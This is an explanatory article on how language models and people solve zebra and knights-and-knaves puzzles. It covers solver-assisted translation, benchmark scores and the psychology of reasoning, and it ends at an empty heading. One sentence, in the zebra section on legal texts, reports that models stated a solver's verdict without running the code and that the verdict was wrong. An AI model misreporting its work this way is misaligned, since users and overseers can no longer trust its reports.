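The system that Skaisgiris and colleagues built, NeuralExactCover, gives the language model an even narrower job. Applied to the puzzle about Arnold, Eric and Peter, it works as follows:

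1. The model rewrites the puzzle so that every value carries the name of its attribute. "Milk" becomes "drink@milk" and "the cook" becomes "hobby@cooking".
2. It calls a function that sets up the puzzle, giving the number of houses, the number of clues and the values of each attribute.
3. It translates each clue into one call to one of ten functions. For clue 4, it would call the function for "directly left of" with the cook and the milk drinker. The instructions tell it not to solve the puzzle and to translate each clue without reference to the others.
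4. A program turns the calls into an exact cover problem, and a solver looks for solutions.
5. If there is exactly one solution, the system returns it. Otherwise the model gets another try.

An exact cover problem consists of items and options, where each option covers some of the items. The task is to choose options that together cover every item exactly once. In this puzzle, the items are the nine cells and the six clues. Putting milk in the drink cell of house 2 is one option, and there are 27 options of this kind.

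Each clue also has its own options, one for every way to satisfy it. Clue 4 has two: the cook in house 1 and milk in house 2, or the cook in house 2 and milk in house 3. The options chosen for different clues must agree on where each value is. Clue 6 allows milk only in house 1 or 3, so only the second option for clue 4 remains.

Before running the solver, the program checks that there are as many calls as clues. If the solver then finds no solution, the program sends the model a message that its constraints conflict. If the solver finds several, the message is that there should be only one. In both cases the model also receives its earlier calls and has to change at least one, but the message doesn't identify which.

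The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by three models with freely available weights. The largest ZebraLogic puzzles have search spaces of at least 10<sup>10</sup>. ZebraExtreme is a new set of 400 puzzles with seven or eight houses and five to ten attributes, and its largest search space is about 10<sup>46</sup>.

| Model | Puzzles | Alone | Translating once | Translating with feedback |
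|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | ZebraLogic, all | 70.9 | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| | ZebraLogic, smallest | 99.4 | 95.9 | 98.4 |
| | ZebraLogic, largest | 6.5 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| | ZebraExtreme | 0.5 | 43.75 | 46.75 |
| Devstral Small 2 | ZebraLogic, all | no result | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| | ZebraLogic, largest | no result | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| | ZebraExtreme | no result | 58.75 | 60.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | ZebraLogic, all | 48.9 | 69.4 | 84.7 |
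| | ZebraLogic, largest | 0 | 8.0 | 33.5 |
| | ZebraExtreme | 0 | 75.25 | 84.75 |

Devstral has no results for working alone because of a technical error in processing its output.

### Reading, inference and the token limit

Qwen solved 6.5% of the largest ZebraLogic puzzles by itself. When it only translated the text into constraints, a solver solved 85.5%. Qwen could therefore translate at least 79% of the puzzles well enough for the solver but couldn't solve them by itself, so poor reading cannot explain most of its failures.

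Part of the gap comes from a limit on output, so inference can't explain all of it. Skaisgiris and colleagues allowed models working alone 4,096 tokens per ZebraLogic puzzle, and a model that reaches the limit before giving its answer fails no matter how well it was reasoning. Translation needs less output because it takes about one call per clue and no search.

The token limit seems to have affected some of the translators too. When gpt-oss-20b translated in one pass, it solved 8% of the largest ZebraLogic puzzles. It solved 86% of the puzzles in the smaller of ZebraExtreme's two size classes, which are harder but had a higher limit of 30,720 tokens.

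Truncation is unlikely to explain Qwen's whole gap. With the higher limit, Qwen working alone still solved only 0.5% of ZebraExtreme, compared with 43.75% when it translated. But those puzzles are also larger, so a direct test would be to run the model alone on the same ZebraLogic puzzles with both limits. The comparison also doesn't show that language models in general can't do the inference, since OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, working alone, scores 91.7% on ZebraLogic's public ranking.

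The translation task is also easier than reading a puzzle unaided. The ten functions match the kinds of clue in the puzzles, the instructions include a worked example, and the program supplies the rule that every value belongs to exactly one house. The model therefore never has to infer an unstated rule, though such a rule was the strongest constraint in the gallery puzzle.

On the other hand, some translations fail even though the model has understood the clues. When Skaisgiris and colleagues adapted Logic-LM to the same puzzles, Qwen solved 66% of the largest ones, about 20 percentage points lower than with NeuralExactCover. The clues were the same, but Qwen had to translate them into a different form. On the smallest puzzles, Qwen did slightly better alone than when translating in one pass, so the translation itself introduces errors.

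For clues written from templates, most failures on large puzzles come from inference, including reasoning that the model has no room to finish. Devstral's errors also support this. It failed on 21 of the 1,000 ZebraLogic puzzles, and Skaisgiris and colleagues traced 18 of the failures to the translation. In six of these, the model left out its reasoning and its calls entirely. In ten, it made things up or followed the procedure incorrectly, for example by omitting the call that sets up the puzzle. Only two came from ambiguous clues.

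### Misreadings that a solver cannot catch

One of the ambiguous puzzles has two houses, with both "pet" and "animal" as attributes. The pets are a cat and a dog, and the animals are a horse and a cat. One clue puts the pop fan directly to the left of "the person who has a cat". The program that generated the puzzle used "cat" here for the pet, but Devstral interpreted it as the animal.

Skaisgiris and colleagues report that this choice made the constraints contradictory. But the five calls they list have exactly one solution, in which Eric lives in house 1 with the pet cat and the horse, and Arnold lives in house 2 with the dog and the animal cat. In the official solution, Eric has the dog and the animal cat. Both readings of the clue give a puzzle with a unique solution, so neither the text nor the number of solutions shows which reading is right.

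The three-house puzzle shows the same limit without any ambiguity. If a model overlooks the word "immediately" in clue 4, the solver finds the three solutions mentioned earlier, and if the model gives milk to Arnold as well as to Eric, the solver finds none. Either result triggers the feedback. But if the model drops the "not" from clue 1 and puts Arnold in house 1, the solver finds exactly one solution, with Arnold, Peter and Eric in houses 1, 2 and 3, and NeuralExactCover would accept it.

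*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists standard translation errors such as adding or omitting a negation, confusing "all" with "some", reversing an "if", leaving out a statement and inventing one. Checking the number of solutions catches these errors only when they change that number.

When the check catches an error, it relies on the designers' knowledge that zebra puzzles are made to have one solution, which is not stated in any clue. Lev and colleagues similarly knew that each exam question has one right answer. If a clue were missing from the printed puzzle, a correct translation would have several solutions, and the feedback would prompt the model to change it.

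The main result doesn't depend on this feedback, which added three percentage points to Qwen's score on the largest ZebraLogic puzzles and left Devstral's overall score unchanged. gpt-oss-20b gained more, but part of that gain may have come simply from having a second chance to finish after running out of tokens.

GPT-4's trouble with the admission-test questions suggests that human-written text is much harder to translate than templated text, although GPT-4 is now an old model. In the more recent *Know Your Limits* (2026), language models translating legal texts added assumptions that the source didn't contain, such as obligations that continue after an agreement ends. When they reasoned without a solver, they often missed constraints that the text only implied. In some cases they reported a solver's verdict without having run the code, and the actual verdict was different. Legal texts aren't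 guaranteed to have a single solution, so the uniqueness check that works for zebra puzzles isn't available for them.

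## Knights and knaves: testing suppositions about who lies

Zebra clues come in many forms and need many kinds of constraint, but every statement in a knights-and-knaves puzzle fits a single pattern. Translating the statements into logic is therefore fairly simple once the reader has sorted out names and pronouns. Inference is harder because the reader doesn't know at the start which statements to believe.

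### One constraint per speaker

Each speaker becomes a variable that is true for a knight and false for a knave. Each statement becomes the constraint "the speaker is a knight if and only if the statement is true". This covers both types, since a knight's statement must be true and a knave's must be false. A solver can check these constraints directly. According to *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, this makes the puzzles well suited to reasoning guided by a solver.

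In the puzzle about Bart, Dave, Rex and Sue, let B mean "Bart is a knight", and define D, R and S the same way for the other three. The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

| Speaker | Statement | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Bart | Rex and Dave are both knights or both knaves | B ⇔ (R ⇔ D) |
| Dave | Sue is a knave | D ⇔ ¬S |
| Rex | Bart is a knave | R ⇔ ¬B |
| Sue | Rex is a knight and Dave is a knave | S ⇔ (R ∧ ¬D) |

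### Solving the puzzle by supposition

Most people would start by supposing that one speaker is a knight and working out the consequences:

1. Suppose Bart is a knight. Then Rex and Dave are of the same type.
2. Rex calls Bart a knave. Under the supposition that is false, so Rex is a knave.
3. Dave is of the same type as Rex, so he is a knave too.
4. Dave calls Sue a knave. That must be false, so Sue is a knight.
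5. Sue says that Rex is a knight. As a knight she must be right, but step 2 made Rex a knave.

The contradiction shows that Bart is a knave. Rex is therefore right about him, so Rex is a knight. Bart's statement is false, so Rex and Dave are of different types, and Dave is a knave. Dave's statement is false, so Sue is a knight. Her statement is true, as a knight's must be.

The amount of work depends on which supposition the reader tries first. If the reader supposes that Sue is a knight, her statement gives the types of Rex and Dave, Rex's statement gives Bart's, and everything is consistent. If the reader supposes that Sue is a knave, Dave is a knight, which makes Sue's statement false whatever Rex is, so the types of Bart and Rex remain open. The reader then has to make a second supposition inside the first. If Rex is a knight, Bart is a knave whose statement is true, and if Rex is a knave,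 Bart is a knight whose statement is false. Both cases are contradictions, and the reader has to rule out both before rejecting the supposition that Sue is a knave.

### Solving it with a table

The other method is to try all 16 assignments. The last column lists the speakers whose statements don't fit their type.

| Bart | Dave | Rex | Sue | Statements that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | knight | knight | Dave, Rex, Sue |
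| knight | knight | knight | knave | Rex |
| knight | knight | knave | knight | Bart, Dave, Sue |
| knight | knight | knave | knave | Bart |
| knight | knave | knight | knight | Bart, Rex |
| knight | knave | knight | knave | Bart, Dave, Rex, Sue |
| knight | knave | knave | knight | Sue |
| knight | knave | knave | knave | Dave |
| knave | knight | knight | knight | Bart, Dave, Sue |
| knave | knight | knight | knave | Bart |
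| knave | knight | knave | knight | Dave, Rex, Sue |
| knave | knight | knave | knave | Rex |
| **knave** | **knave** | **knight** | **knight** | **none** |
| knave | knave | knight | knave | Dave, Sue |
| knave | knave | knave | knight | Bart, Rex, Sue |
| knave | knave | knave | knave | Bart, Dave, Rex |

Six of the 15 wrong assignments fail on only one statement. Supposing that Bart is a knight leads to one of these six, which fits every statement except Sue's. A reader who stopped at step 4 would have a type for each speaker and a plausible but wrong answer.

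### Suppositions, facts and false statements

Solving the puzzle with the table requires no suppositions, but anyone working without it must keep suppositions separate from established facts. In step 2, "Rex is a knave" depends on the supposition that Bart is a knight. When that supposition fails, the reader must withdraw every conclusion that depends on it, even the correct ones. The types derived for Dave and Sue in steps 3 and 4 are correct, but they relied on the failed supposition, so the reader has to derive them again.

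The reader also has to work out what follows when a compound statement is false, and the result is often not the obvious opposite.

| A knave says | What follows |
|---|---|
| "X and Y are both knights" | At least one of them is a knave |
| "X is a knight or Y is a knight" | Both are knaves |
| "If X is a knight, then Y is a knight" | X is a knight and Y is a knave |
| "X is a knight if and only if Y is a knight" | X and Y are of different types |

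The entry for "or" assumes that both parts can be true. *Knights and Knaves*, a page in a Kansas State University online textbook, tells students to read the word this way. If "or" meant "one but not both", the knave's statement would also be false when X and Y are both knights. The entry for "if" follows the logicians' convention that an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A knave's "if" statement therefore reveals two types at once, which everyday usage would hardly suggest.

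*Exploring the Limitations of LLMs Logical Reasoning Capabilities Using Knights and Knaves* (Scholz, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, reproduces a wrong answer by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that shows how a model can fail on these puzzles. In this puzzle, doctors tell the truth and detectives lie. Ephram says that Verlie and Lynwood are both detectives. Lynwood says that Verlie and Ephram are both doctors. Verlie says that Lynwood is a doctor and Ephram is a detective. The solution is that Ephram is a doctor and the other two are detectives.

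Gemini first supposed that Ephram was a detective and concluded that Lynwood and Verlie were doctors. It accepted Lynwood's statement as consistent with this, even though Lynwood, as a truthful doctor, would be calling Ephram a doctor. Gemini then supposed, correctly, that Ephram was a doctor, and worked out that Lynwood's statement had to be false. The statement is false because Verlie is a detective, but Gemini required the part about Ephram to be false as well. It therefore wrongly found a contradiction and rejected the true solution. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solved a puzzle with the same logic, in which the characters were chefs and hairdressers.

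### What makes a puzzle hard

Each extra speaker doubles the number of possible assignments, but a puzzle with more speakers isn't always harder. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives an example with five speakers. Eurydice says that Victoria is both a knight and a knave, which is impossible, so Eurydice is a knave. Victoria says that Eurydice is not a knave, so Victoria is a knave too. Quillan calls Henry a knave, and Henry says that he or Quillan is a knight. If Henry were a knave, Quillan would be a knight, and Henry's statement would be true. So Henry is a knight and Quillan is a knave. Thorsten says that Eurydice is a knight or Quillan is a knave, so he is a knight. Solving the puzzle takes one short supposition, no more than the puzzle about Bart.

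*Honesty over Accuracy* classes this puzzle as easy. It labels difficulty by how many nested "if" statements a puzzle has and whether it contains "if and only if". This is a reasonable rough guide, since each layer of nesting adds another condition to evaluate and perhaps negate. But an "if and only if" can also make a puzzle easier. In an example from *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." Zoey must be a knave whether Oliver is a knight or not. If he is a knight, his statement is true, so Zoey is a knave. If he is a knave, his statement is false, so exactly one of its halves is true. "Oliver is a knight" is false, so "Zoey is a knave" is true. A reader who knows this pattern can skip these cases and go straight to Zoey's statement that Oliver is not a knight.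 Since Zoey is a knave, that statement is false, and Oliver is a knight.

The number of suppositions a reader has to make, especially nested ones, is probably a better measure of a puzzle's difficulty than the number of speakers or the logical vocabulary. That number depends on where the reader starts and which patterns they notice, so it isn't a fixed property of the puzzle.

No known way of choosing the first supposition makes every large puzzle easy. Scholz proves that deciding whether a knights-and-knaves puzzle has a solution is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a method fast enough for every large puzzle would also lead to fast methods for a huge family of other problems, and nobody knows of one. The proof turns a standard NP-complete problem, built from conditions such as "a or b or c", into a puzzle. For each condition, a speaker says, "I am a knave, and a, b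 and c are all knaves." No knight can say this, so the speaker is a knave and the statement is false. Since "I am a knave" is true, the rest must be false, so at least one of a, b and c is a knight. The result matters only for very large puzzles, because a program can try every assignment in a small one.

### How people solve the puzzles

Psychologists began studying the puzzles in 1989, when Lance Rips published experiments in which people solved puzzles modelled on Smullyan's. Elqayam (2005) recounts the ensuing dispute in *Mental Models, Model-theoretic Semantics, and the Psychosemantic Conception of Truth*. Rips argued that people reason much as a logician writes a proof, by applying rules of inference to statements held in memory. He added four rules to define knights and knaves. The five steps about Bart are a proof of this kind. In his theory, a puzzle is harder if its proof is longer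 or needs rules that come to mind less readily.

Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne replied in 1990 that following every supposition to its end would overload most people's memory. They argued that people instead build mental models, representations of possible situations that are unrelated to language models. People can also observe their own reasoning and develop simpler strategies. For example, someone might notice that an accuser and the accused are always of different types. The reader then knows, without supposing anything, that Bart and Rex are of different types, and so are Dave and Sue. Johnson-Laird and Byrne reanalysed Rips's results and found that people did better on puzzles that a simple strategy could solve than on those that required the full chain of suppositions.

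The disagreement was partly about whether a theory of reasoning needs the concept of truth. Rips wanted to show that rules operating on the form of sentences were enough, even for puzzles about truth and lies. Johnson-Laird and Byrne thought nobody could explain this kind of reasoning without the concept of truth.

In *Reasoning from Suppositions*, Byrne, Handley and Johnson-Laird (1995) looked more closely at where people go wrong by asking them whether a supposition was consistent with what two speakers had said. In one problem, Ann says that she and Beth are both telling the truth, and Beth says that Ann is telling the truth. The supposition that Ann is telling the truth and Beth is lying is inconsistent, because if Ann's statement is true, Beth is telling the truth too. People found such problems harder than ones with factual statements, such as Ann saying that she and Beth live in Dublin.

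Schroyens, Schaeken and d’Ydewalle (1996), in *Meta-Propositional Reasoning with Knight-Knave Problems*, gave some people a hypothesis about who was lying. A correct hypothesis led to more right answers than no hypothesis, and an incorrect one led to fewer. An earlier experiment by Byrne and Handley had found that incorrect hypotheses did no such harm. Schroyens and colleagues then reworded the hypotheses so that people would be less likely to accept them outright, but the results were the same. The effect disappeared only when people received two hypotheses, probably because people with a single hypothesis try to confirm it instead of looking for a contradiction.

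These results don't clearly favour either theory. Schroyens (1997) reviewed his own studies in *Meta-Propositional Reasoning About the Truth or Falsity of Propositions* and found little evidence for one of Johnson-Laird and Byrne's proposed short cuts, which involves reasoning backwards. He also found that people don't always search through all the possibilities, which counts against Rips. In his view, both theories had explained people's strategies largely with ad hoc additions. If a puzzle has only one solution, a reader can solve it without a complete search by finding an assignment and checking it fully. In one of PuzzTE's ambiguous puzzles, stopping there would lead the reader to think an undetermined type was settled.

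Elqayam studied how students treat the sentences "I am a knave" and "I am a knight". No islander can say "I am a knave", but both types can say "I am a knight", so it doesn't reveal which type the speaker is. The students judged compound statements that contained one of these sentences. When the logic gave no definite truth value, they still answered "true" or "false" about 50% of the time if the sentence was "I am a knight", but only 23% of the time if it was "I am a knave". Elqayam concludes that people notice the paradox in "I am a knave" but tend to treat "I am a knight" as true. A puzzle solver who did this would mistake a knave who said "I am a knight" for a knight.

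### TruthQuest and the errors of 2024

*Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) introduced TruthQuest, a set of 2,400 knights-and-knaves puzzles for language models. The puzzles have three to six speakers and use three sets of statement types. One set contains claims about the speaker, about someone else, and about two people joined by "and". The other two add "if" and "if and only if". Each combination of size and statement set has 200 puzzles. A model has to identify every speaker correctly.

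Mondorf and Plank tested six models with freely available weights. In most cases, the five weaker ones did little better than guessing, and sometimes they did worse. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Meta's Llama 3 70B, the strongest of the six, solved with no examples and after seeing eight worked solutions.

| Statement set | Worked solutions shown | 3 speakers | 4 speakers | 5 speakers | 6 speakers |
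|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With claims about the speaker | none | 29 | 22 | 13 | 10 |
| | eight | 60 | 26 | 21 | 20 |
| With "if" | none | 32 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| | eight | 33 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| With "if and only if" | none | 29 | 18 | 11 | 6 |
| | eight | 37 | 20 | 12 | 10 |

The worked solutions helped most with the smallest puzzles that had no "if" statements. With four speakers, most of that advantage was gone. The number of speakers had a much larger effect than the kind of statement.

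Two trained annotators read 360 responses from Llama 3 70B and its smaller version, Llama 3 8B, and looked for six kinds of error:

- repeating a statement from the puzzle incorrectly
- taking every statement to be true
- confusing what knights and knaves do, for example by assuming that knaves tell the truth
- drawing the wrong consequences from a statement that may be false
- asserting someone's type without a reason
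- contradicting an earlier conclusion without comment

The smaller model made many kinds of error, including confusion about truth and lies. The larger one, after seeing worked solutions, failed mainly at drawing consequences from statements that might be false. A typical mistake was to overlook some of the three possibilities that remain when an "and" statement is false. The annotators agreed fairly well about this kind of error, but no better than chance about the larger model's unsupported assertions. The finding about false statements is therefore more reliable than a full ranking of the six kinds of error would be.

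In Mondorf and Plank's example, the printed formula mistranslates the statement "I am a knight". Greeny says that Pinky is a knave, Bluey says "I am a knight", and Pinky says that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave. Bluey's statement should add no constraint, but the formula requires Bluey to be a knight. The error doesn't change the solution, because the other two statements already show that only Pinky is a knave. But if the program that generated the puzzles had the same error, some puzzles in which characters make claims about themselves could have more than one solution.

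### Scores since 2025

A year later, much smaller models did better on the same puzzles. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) tested two of them in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), solved 47.2% of TruthQuest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 63.4%. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, had averaged about 17% when given no examples.

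To see how the models reasoned, Zhang and colleagues also read 100 answers from each model to each of five prompts, four of which prescribed a strategy. Without a prescribed strategy, Phi-4 worked from suppositions in 88% of its answers and the DeepSeek model in 64%. Telling them to use this method raised the figures to 99% and 81% but didn't improve accuracy, and the other three strategies made little difference to accuracy. Phi-4 solved 82.9% of the puzzles in at least one of its attempts with different strategies. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that choosing the right strategy for each puzzle could help a great deal. But part of the gain must come from having several attempts, since a model that samples its answers at random will sometimes succeed on a second try with the same strategy.

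Scholz tested stronger models on new puzzles in which each speaker joins several claims about other people's types with "and". On 600 puzzles with three to five speakers, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 46%, with a high of 70% on the simplest puzzles and a low of 34%. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o4-mini averaged 93% and 97%.

Scholz then gave o4-mini puzzles with up to 17 speakers, which allow 131,072 assignments. Accuracy fell gradually, to a low of 60% on puzzles with 17 speakers who each made claims about 12 people. It stayed at 80% or above when the statements covered only two people, or everyone except the speaker. Scholz suggests that short statements are quicker to confirm if the speaker is a knight and long ones are easier to expose if the speaker is a knave, while medium ones have neither advantage. Each score comes from 100 puzzles and has a margin of error of up to ten percentage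 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. o4-mini also used more hidden reasoning as the number of speakers increased. In an Apple study of other puzzles, reasoning models began to use less past a certain point, but Scholz found no sign of this.

Small puzzles remain popular for training and for comparing training methods. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) uses puzzles with three to seven people to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and rewards the models for a correct final assignment in the required format. In November 2026, *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* still called puzzles with two inhabitants and nested statements a challenging task. They may be challenging for small models, but are unlikely to be for strong ones.

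Puzzles with three to five speakers stopped being useful for comparing strong reasoning models in 2025. o1-mini and o4-mini both scored close to the maximum, only four percentage points apart. o4-mini scored 60% on larger puzzles, but it dates from April 2025, and the models of late 2026 may score higher. Scholz's puzzles also contain no "or" or "if", so they leave out some of the negations that caused trouble in TruthQuest. Adding speakers easily makes the test harder, but only for models that work without tools. A model that can run code needs only to translate the statements correctly, because a short program can check all 131,072 assignments.

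## Zebra puzzles: keeping track of a grid

Every clue in a zebra puzzle is true. The puzzle is hard because few clues settle a cell by themselves. The reader has to keep partial information until other clues complete it, and each settled cell changes what is still possible elsewhere in the grid.

### Filling in the three-house grid

Five steps solve the puzzle about Arnold, Eric and Peter:

1. Someone lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker (clue 4), so milk is not in house 1. It is not in house 2 either (clue 6), so it is in house 3. The cook is therefore in house 2.
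2. Eric drinks milk (clue 2), so he lives in house 3.
3. Arnold does not live in house 1 (clue 1), and Eric has house 3, so Arnold lives in house 2. That leaves house 1 for Peter.
4. Arnold drinks water (clue 5), so water is in house 2 and tea is in house 1.
5. The photographer does not live in house 1 (clue 3), and the cook has house 2, so photography is in house 3 and gardening is in house 1.

The table shows the grid after each step, with new entries in bold.

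| Step | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | **cooking** | **milk** |
| 2 | | cooking | **Eric**, milk |
| 3 | **Peter** | **Arnold**, cooking | Eric, milk |
| 4 | Peter, **tea** | Arnold, **water**, cooking | Eric, milk |
| 5 | Peter, tea, **gardening** | Arnold, water, cooking | Eric, milk, **photography** |

A reader who takes the clues in their printed order sees less progress at first. The number of assignments that fit the clues read so far falls from 216 to 144, 48, 32, 6, 3 and finally 1. The first three clues eliminate 184 assignments without filling a single cell. Clue 4 then puts Peter in house 1, although it doesn't mention him. Clue 5 shows that he drinks tea, and clue 6 fills the other seven cells.

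### Elimination and search

All five steps are eliminations. In each, the reader uses only the clues and the cells already settled to rule out every place but one for a value, and never has to erase an entry. In a search, the reader instead guesses an entry, works out the consequences, and erases the guess if they lead to a contradiction.

Many readers would search once the fish puzzle leaves only tea and beer for houses 2 and 5. The Norwegian is already in house 1, the horse in house 2 and the Brit in house 3. Suppose the beer drinker, who smokes Bluemasters, is in house 2. The Dane drinks tea, so he must be in house 5. The German smokes Prince, so he can't be in house 2 and must be in house 4. That leaves house 2 for the Swede and his dog, but the horse is already there. The reader has to withdraw the guess and everything that followed from it, including the German's place in house 4, which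 happens to be correct.

Elimination also works here. Only the Dane, the German or the Swede could live in house 2, and the horse rules out the Swede. The Dane drinks tea, and the German can't drink beer because the beer drinker smokes Bluemasters and the German doesn't. Whoever lives in house 2 therefore doesn't drink beer. So whether a puzzle requires a search depends partly on how much the reader can take in at one step.

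According to Lin and colleagues, some of their puzzles can be solved by straightforward deduction, but many require the reader to make assumptions and revise them. They first called this "non-monotonic" reasoning, meaning that new information can overturn a valid conclusion. In their 2025 abstract, they instead wrote of "complex deductive tasks", which is more accurate because a further clue in a zebra puzzle can overturn a guess but never a conclusion that follows from the other clues.

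### What the reader has to store

In the three-house puzzle, each of the nine values could initially be in any of three houses, which gives 27 possibilities to track. Putting milk in house 3 removes four of them, because milk can't be in houses 1 or 2, and tea and water can't be in house 3. It also places Eric, which removes another four. To place him, the reader must remember that Eric drinks milk, a fact learned before either had a house. The reader also has to return to clues already used, as in step 1 with clue 4.

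The record stays fairly small as puzzles grow. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has 216 possibilities to track, but a search space of about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> arrangements.

A reader who searches by guessing must also record which entries depend on which guess. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this record from language models' written reasoning. They define the state of the reasoning at each step as the results established so far, the branches still open and the constraints in force.

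A person can pencil in a guess and erase it, but an ordinary language model writes from left to right and can only add to its text. To change an earlier entry, it has to find the relevant information in its long working and write out again whatever depended on that entry. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* that this makes left-to-right writing a cumbersome way to solve such puzzles.

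### Measures of difficulty

The simplest measure is the size of the search space, which is (N!)<sup>M</sup> for N houses and M attributes. Lin and colleagues use it to sort their puzzles into four groups.

| Houses × attributes | Calculation | Search space | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 2<sup>2</sup> | 4 | small |
| 3 × 3 | 6<sup>3</sup> | 216 | small |
| 3 × 4 | 6<sup>4</sup> | 1,296 | medium |
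| 4 × 3 | 24<sup>3</sup> | 13,824 | medium |
| 4 × 5 | 24<sup>5</sup> | 7,962,624 | large |
| 5 × 5 | 120<sup>5</sup> | about 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | extra large |
| 6 × 6 | 720<sup>6</sup> | about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | extra large |

The groups are divided at a thousand, a million and ten billion possible assignments. Adding a house usually increases the number of assignments more than adding an attribute. A puzzle with three houses and four attributes has as many cells as one with four houses and three attributes, but less than a tenth as many assignments.

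The size of the search space doesn't depend on the clues. If every clue named a house outright, even a six-by-six puzzle would only require copying. Lin and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the average number of conflicts that a widely used solver called Z3 encounters over 32 runs on the puzzle. When Z3 runs out of direct consequences, it guesses, and a conflict occurs when a guess leads to a contradiction. Z3 then backs up and records a new constraint so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by elimination alone, and many conflicts mean a lot of search. The count depends on how Z3 works, so it is only a rough guide to how hard a person or a language model will find the puzzle.

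Zebra puzzles, like knights-and-knaves puzzles, are NP-complete. The proof uses Latin squares, in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column. Deciding whether a partly filled Latin square has a completion is NP-complete, and a zebra puzzle can express the same problem. The attributes serve as rows and the houses as columns. Clues that place a value in a house fill in the given symbols, and clues such as "The musician does not drink tea" keep a symbol from appearing twice in a column.

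No known method is therefore fast on every large zebra puzzle. Lin and colleagues infer that the working a language model needs may grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as puzzles grow without limit, so a particular grid of five or six houses can still be easy. A solver may run into far fewer conflicts, or wrong turns, than there are possible assignments. Lin and colleagues found that most models struggled once a puzzle had more than ten million assignments or caused Z3 more than 20 conflicts.

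### ZebraLogic and the "curse of complexity"

ZebraLogic has 40 puzzles in each of 25 sizes, from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six attributes. Of these puzzles, 320 are small, 280 medium, 200 large and 200 extra-large. The prompt contains one worked example, with three houses and two attributes, which is solved in a few sentences by elimination, without guessing. The model must give its reasoning and completed grid in a fixed format. According to EvalScope's *ZebraLogicBench*, the documentation of a tool for running such tests, the prompt averages about 3,260 characters, so its length is hardly an obstacle.

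Lin and colleagues mainly report puzzle accuracy, the percentage of puzzles in which every cell is right. They also report cell accuracy, the percentage of individual cells that are right. The table shows both for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large | All puzzles | Cell accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
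| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| o1-preview | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 | 71.4 | 75.1 |
| o1-mini | 87.5 | 76.8 | 39.0 | 12.0 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 36.2 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.6 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 13.7 |

The first four are reasoning models, and the others are ordinary language models. Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and took its best result, so its lead over DeepSeek-R1 may not be real.

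Every model did worse on larger puzzles, a decline that Lin and colleagues called the "curse of complexity". *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* reports that even the best ordinary model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 62.5% of the puzzles with three houses and three attributes but only 10% of those with four of each. Larger models did better only on the smaller puzzles. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved twice as many small puzzles as the 8-billion-parameter version, but almost no large ones.

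The lowest cell accuracies suggest that some failures had little to do with logic. Filling in all 1,000 grids at random would get about 25% of the cells right. Llama 3.1 8B got 13.7%, so it probably failed to produce a readable grid for many puzzles. EvalScope counts missing answers separately, so these cases can be distinguished from wrong grids.

### More attempts and longer working

Lin and colleagues also tested whether extra computing time would help. They had GPT-4o answer each puzzle 128 times and counted the puzzle as solved if any answer was right. This raised its score from 31.7% to 69.1%, though it still solved only 7% of the extra-large puzzles. For small puzzles, this method mostly measures luck, since 128 blind guesses would include the right grid about four times in five. But luck can't explain the rise on medium puzzles from 19.6% to 92.9%.

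In practice, someone has to pick the right answer from the 128. Choosing the grid whose cells agreed most with the other answers gave 37.6% with 128 answers and 38.0% with 32. Using a separate model trained to rate answers gave 33.9% with 32 answers. When the researchers told GPT-4o that its answer might be wrong and asked it to look for mistakes, its score rose only to 33.0%, and a second request lowered it to 32.1%. A program that checked each grid against correctly translated clues would always recognise the right one, because only one grid fits.

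Longer reasoning helped more. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens of hidden reasoning per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, the total stopped growing, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the model may have reached the limit of its reasoning capacity. It also tended to write more when it got a puzzle wrong, presumably because those puzzles were harder.

At o1-preview's rate, GPT-4o's average of about 540 tokens per puzzle would cover little more than one conflict. That rate may not apply to other models, but GPT-4o probably failed on large puzzles at least partly because it stopped long before it could have searched them.

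### Scores since 2025

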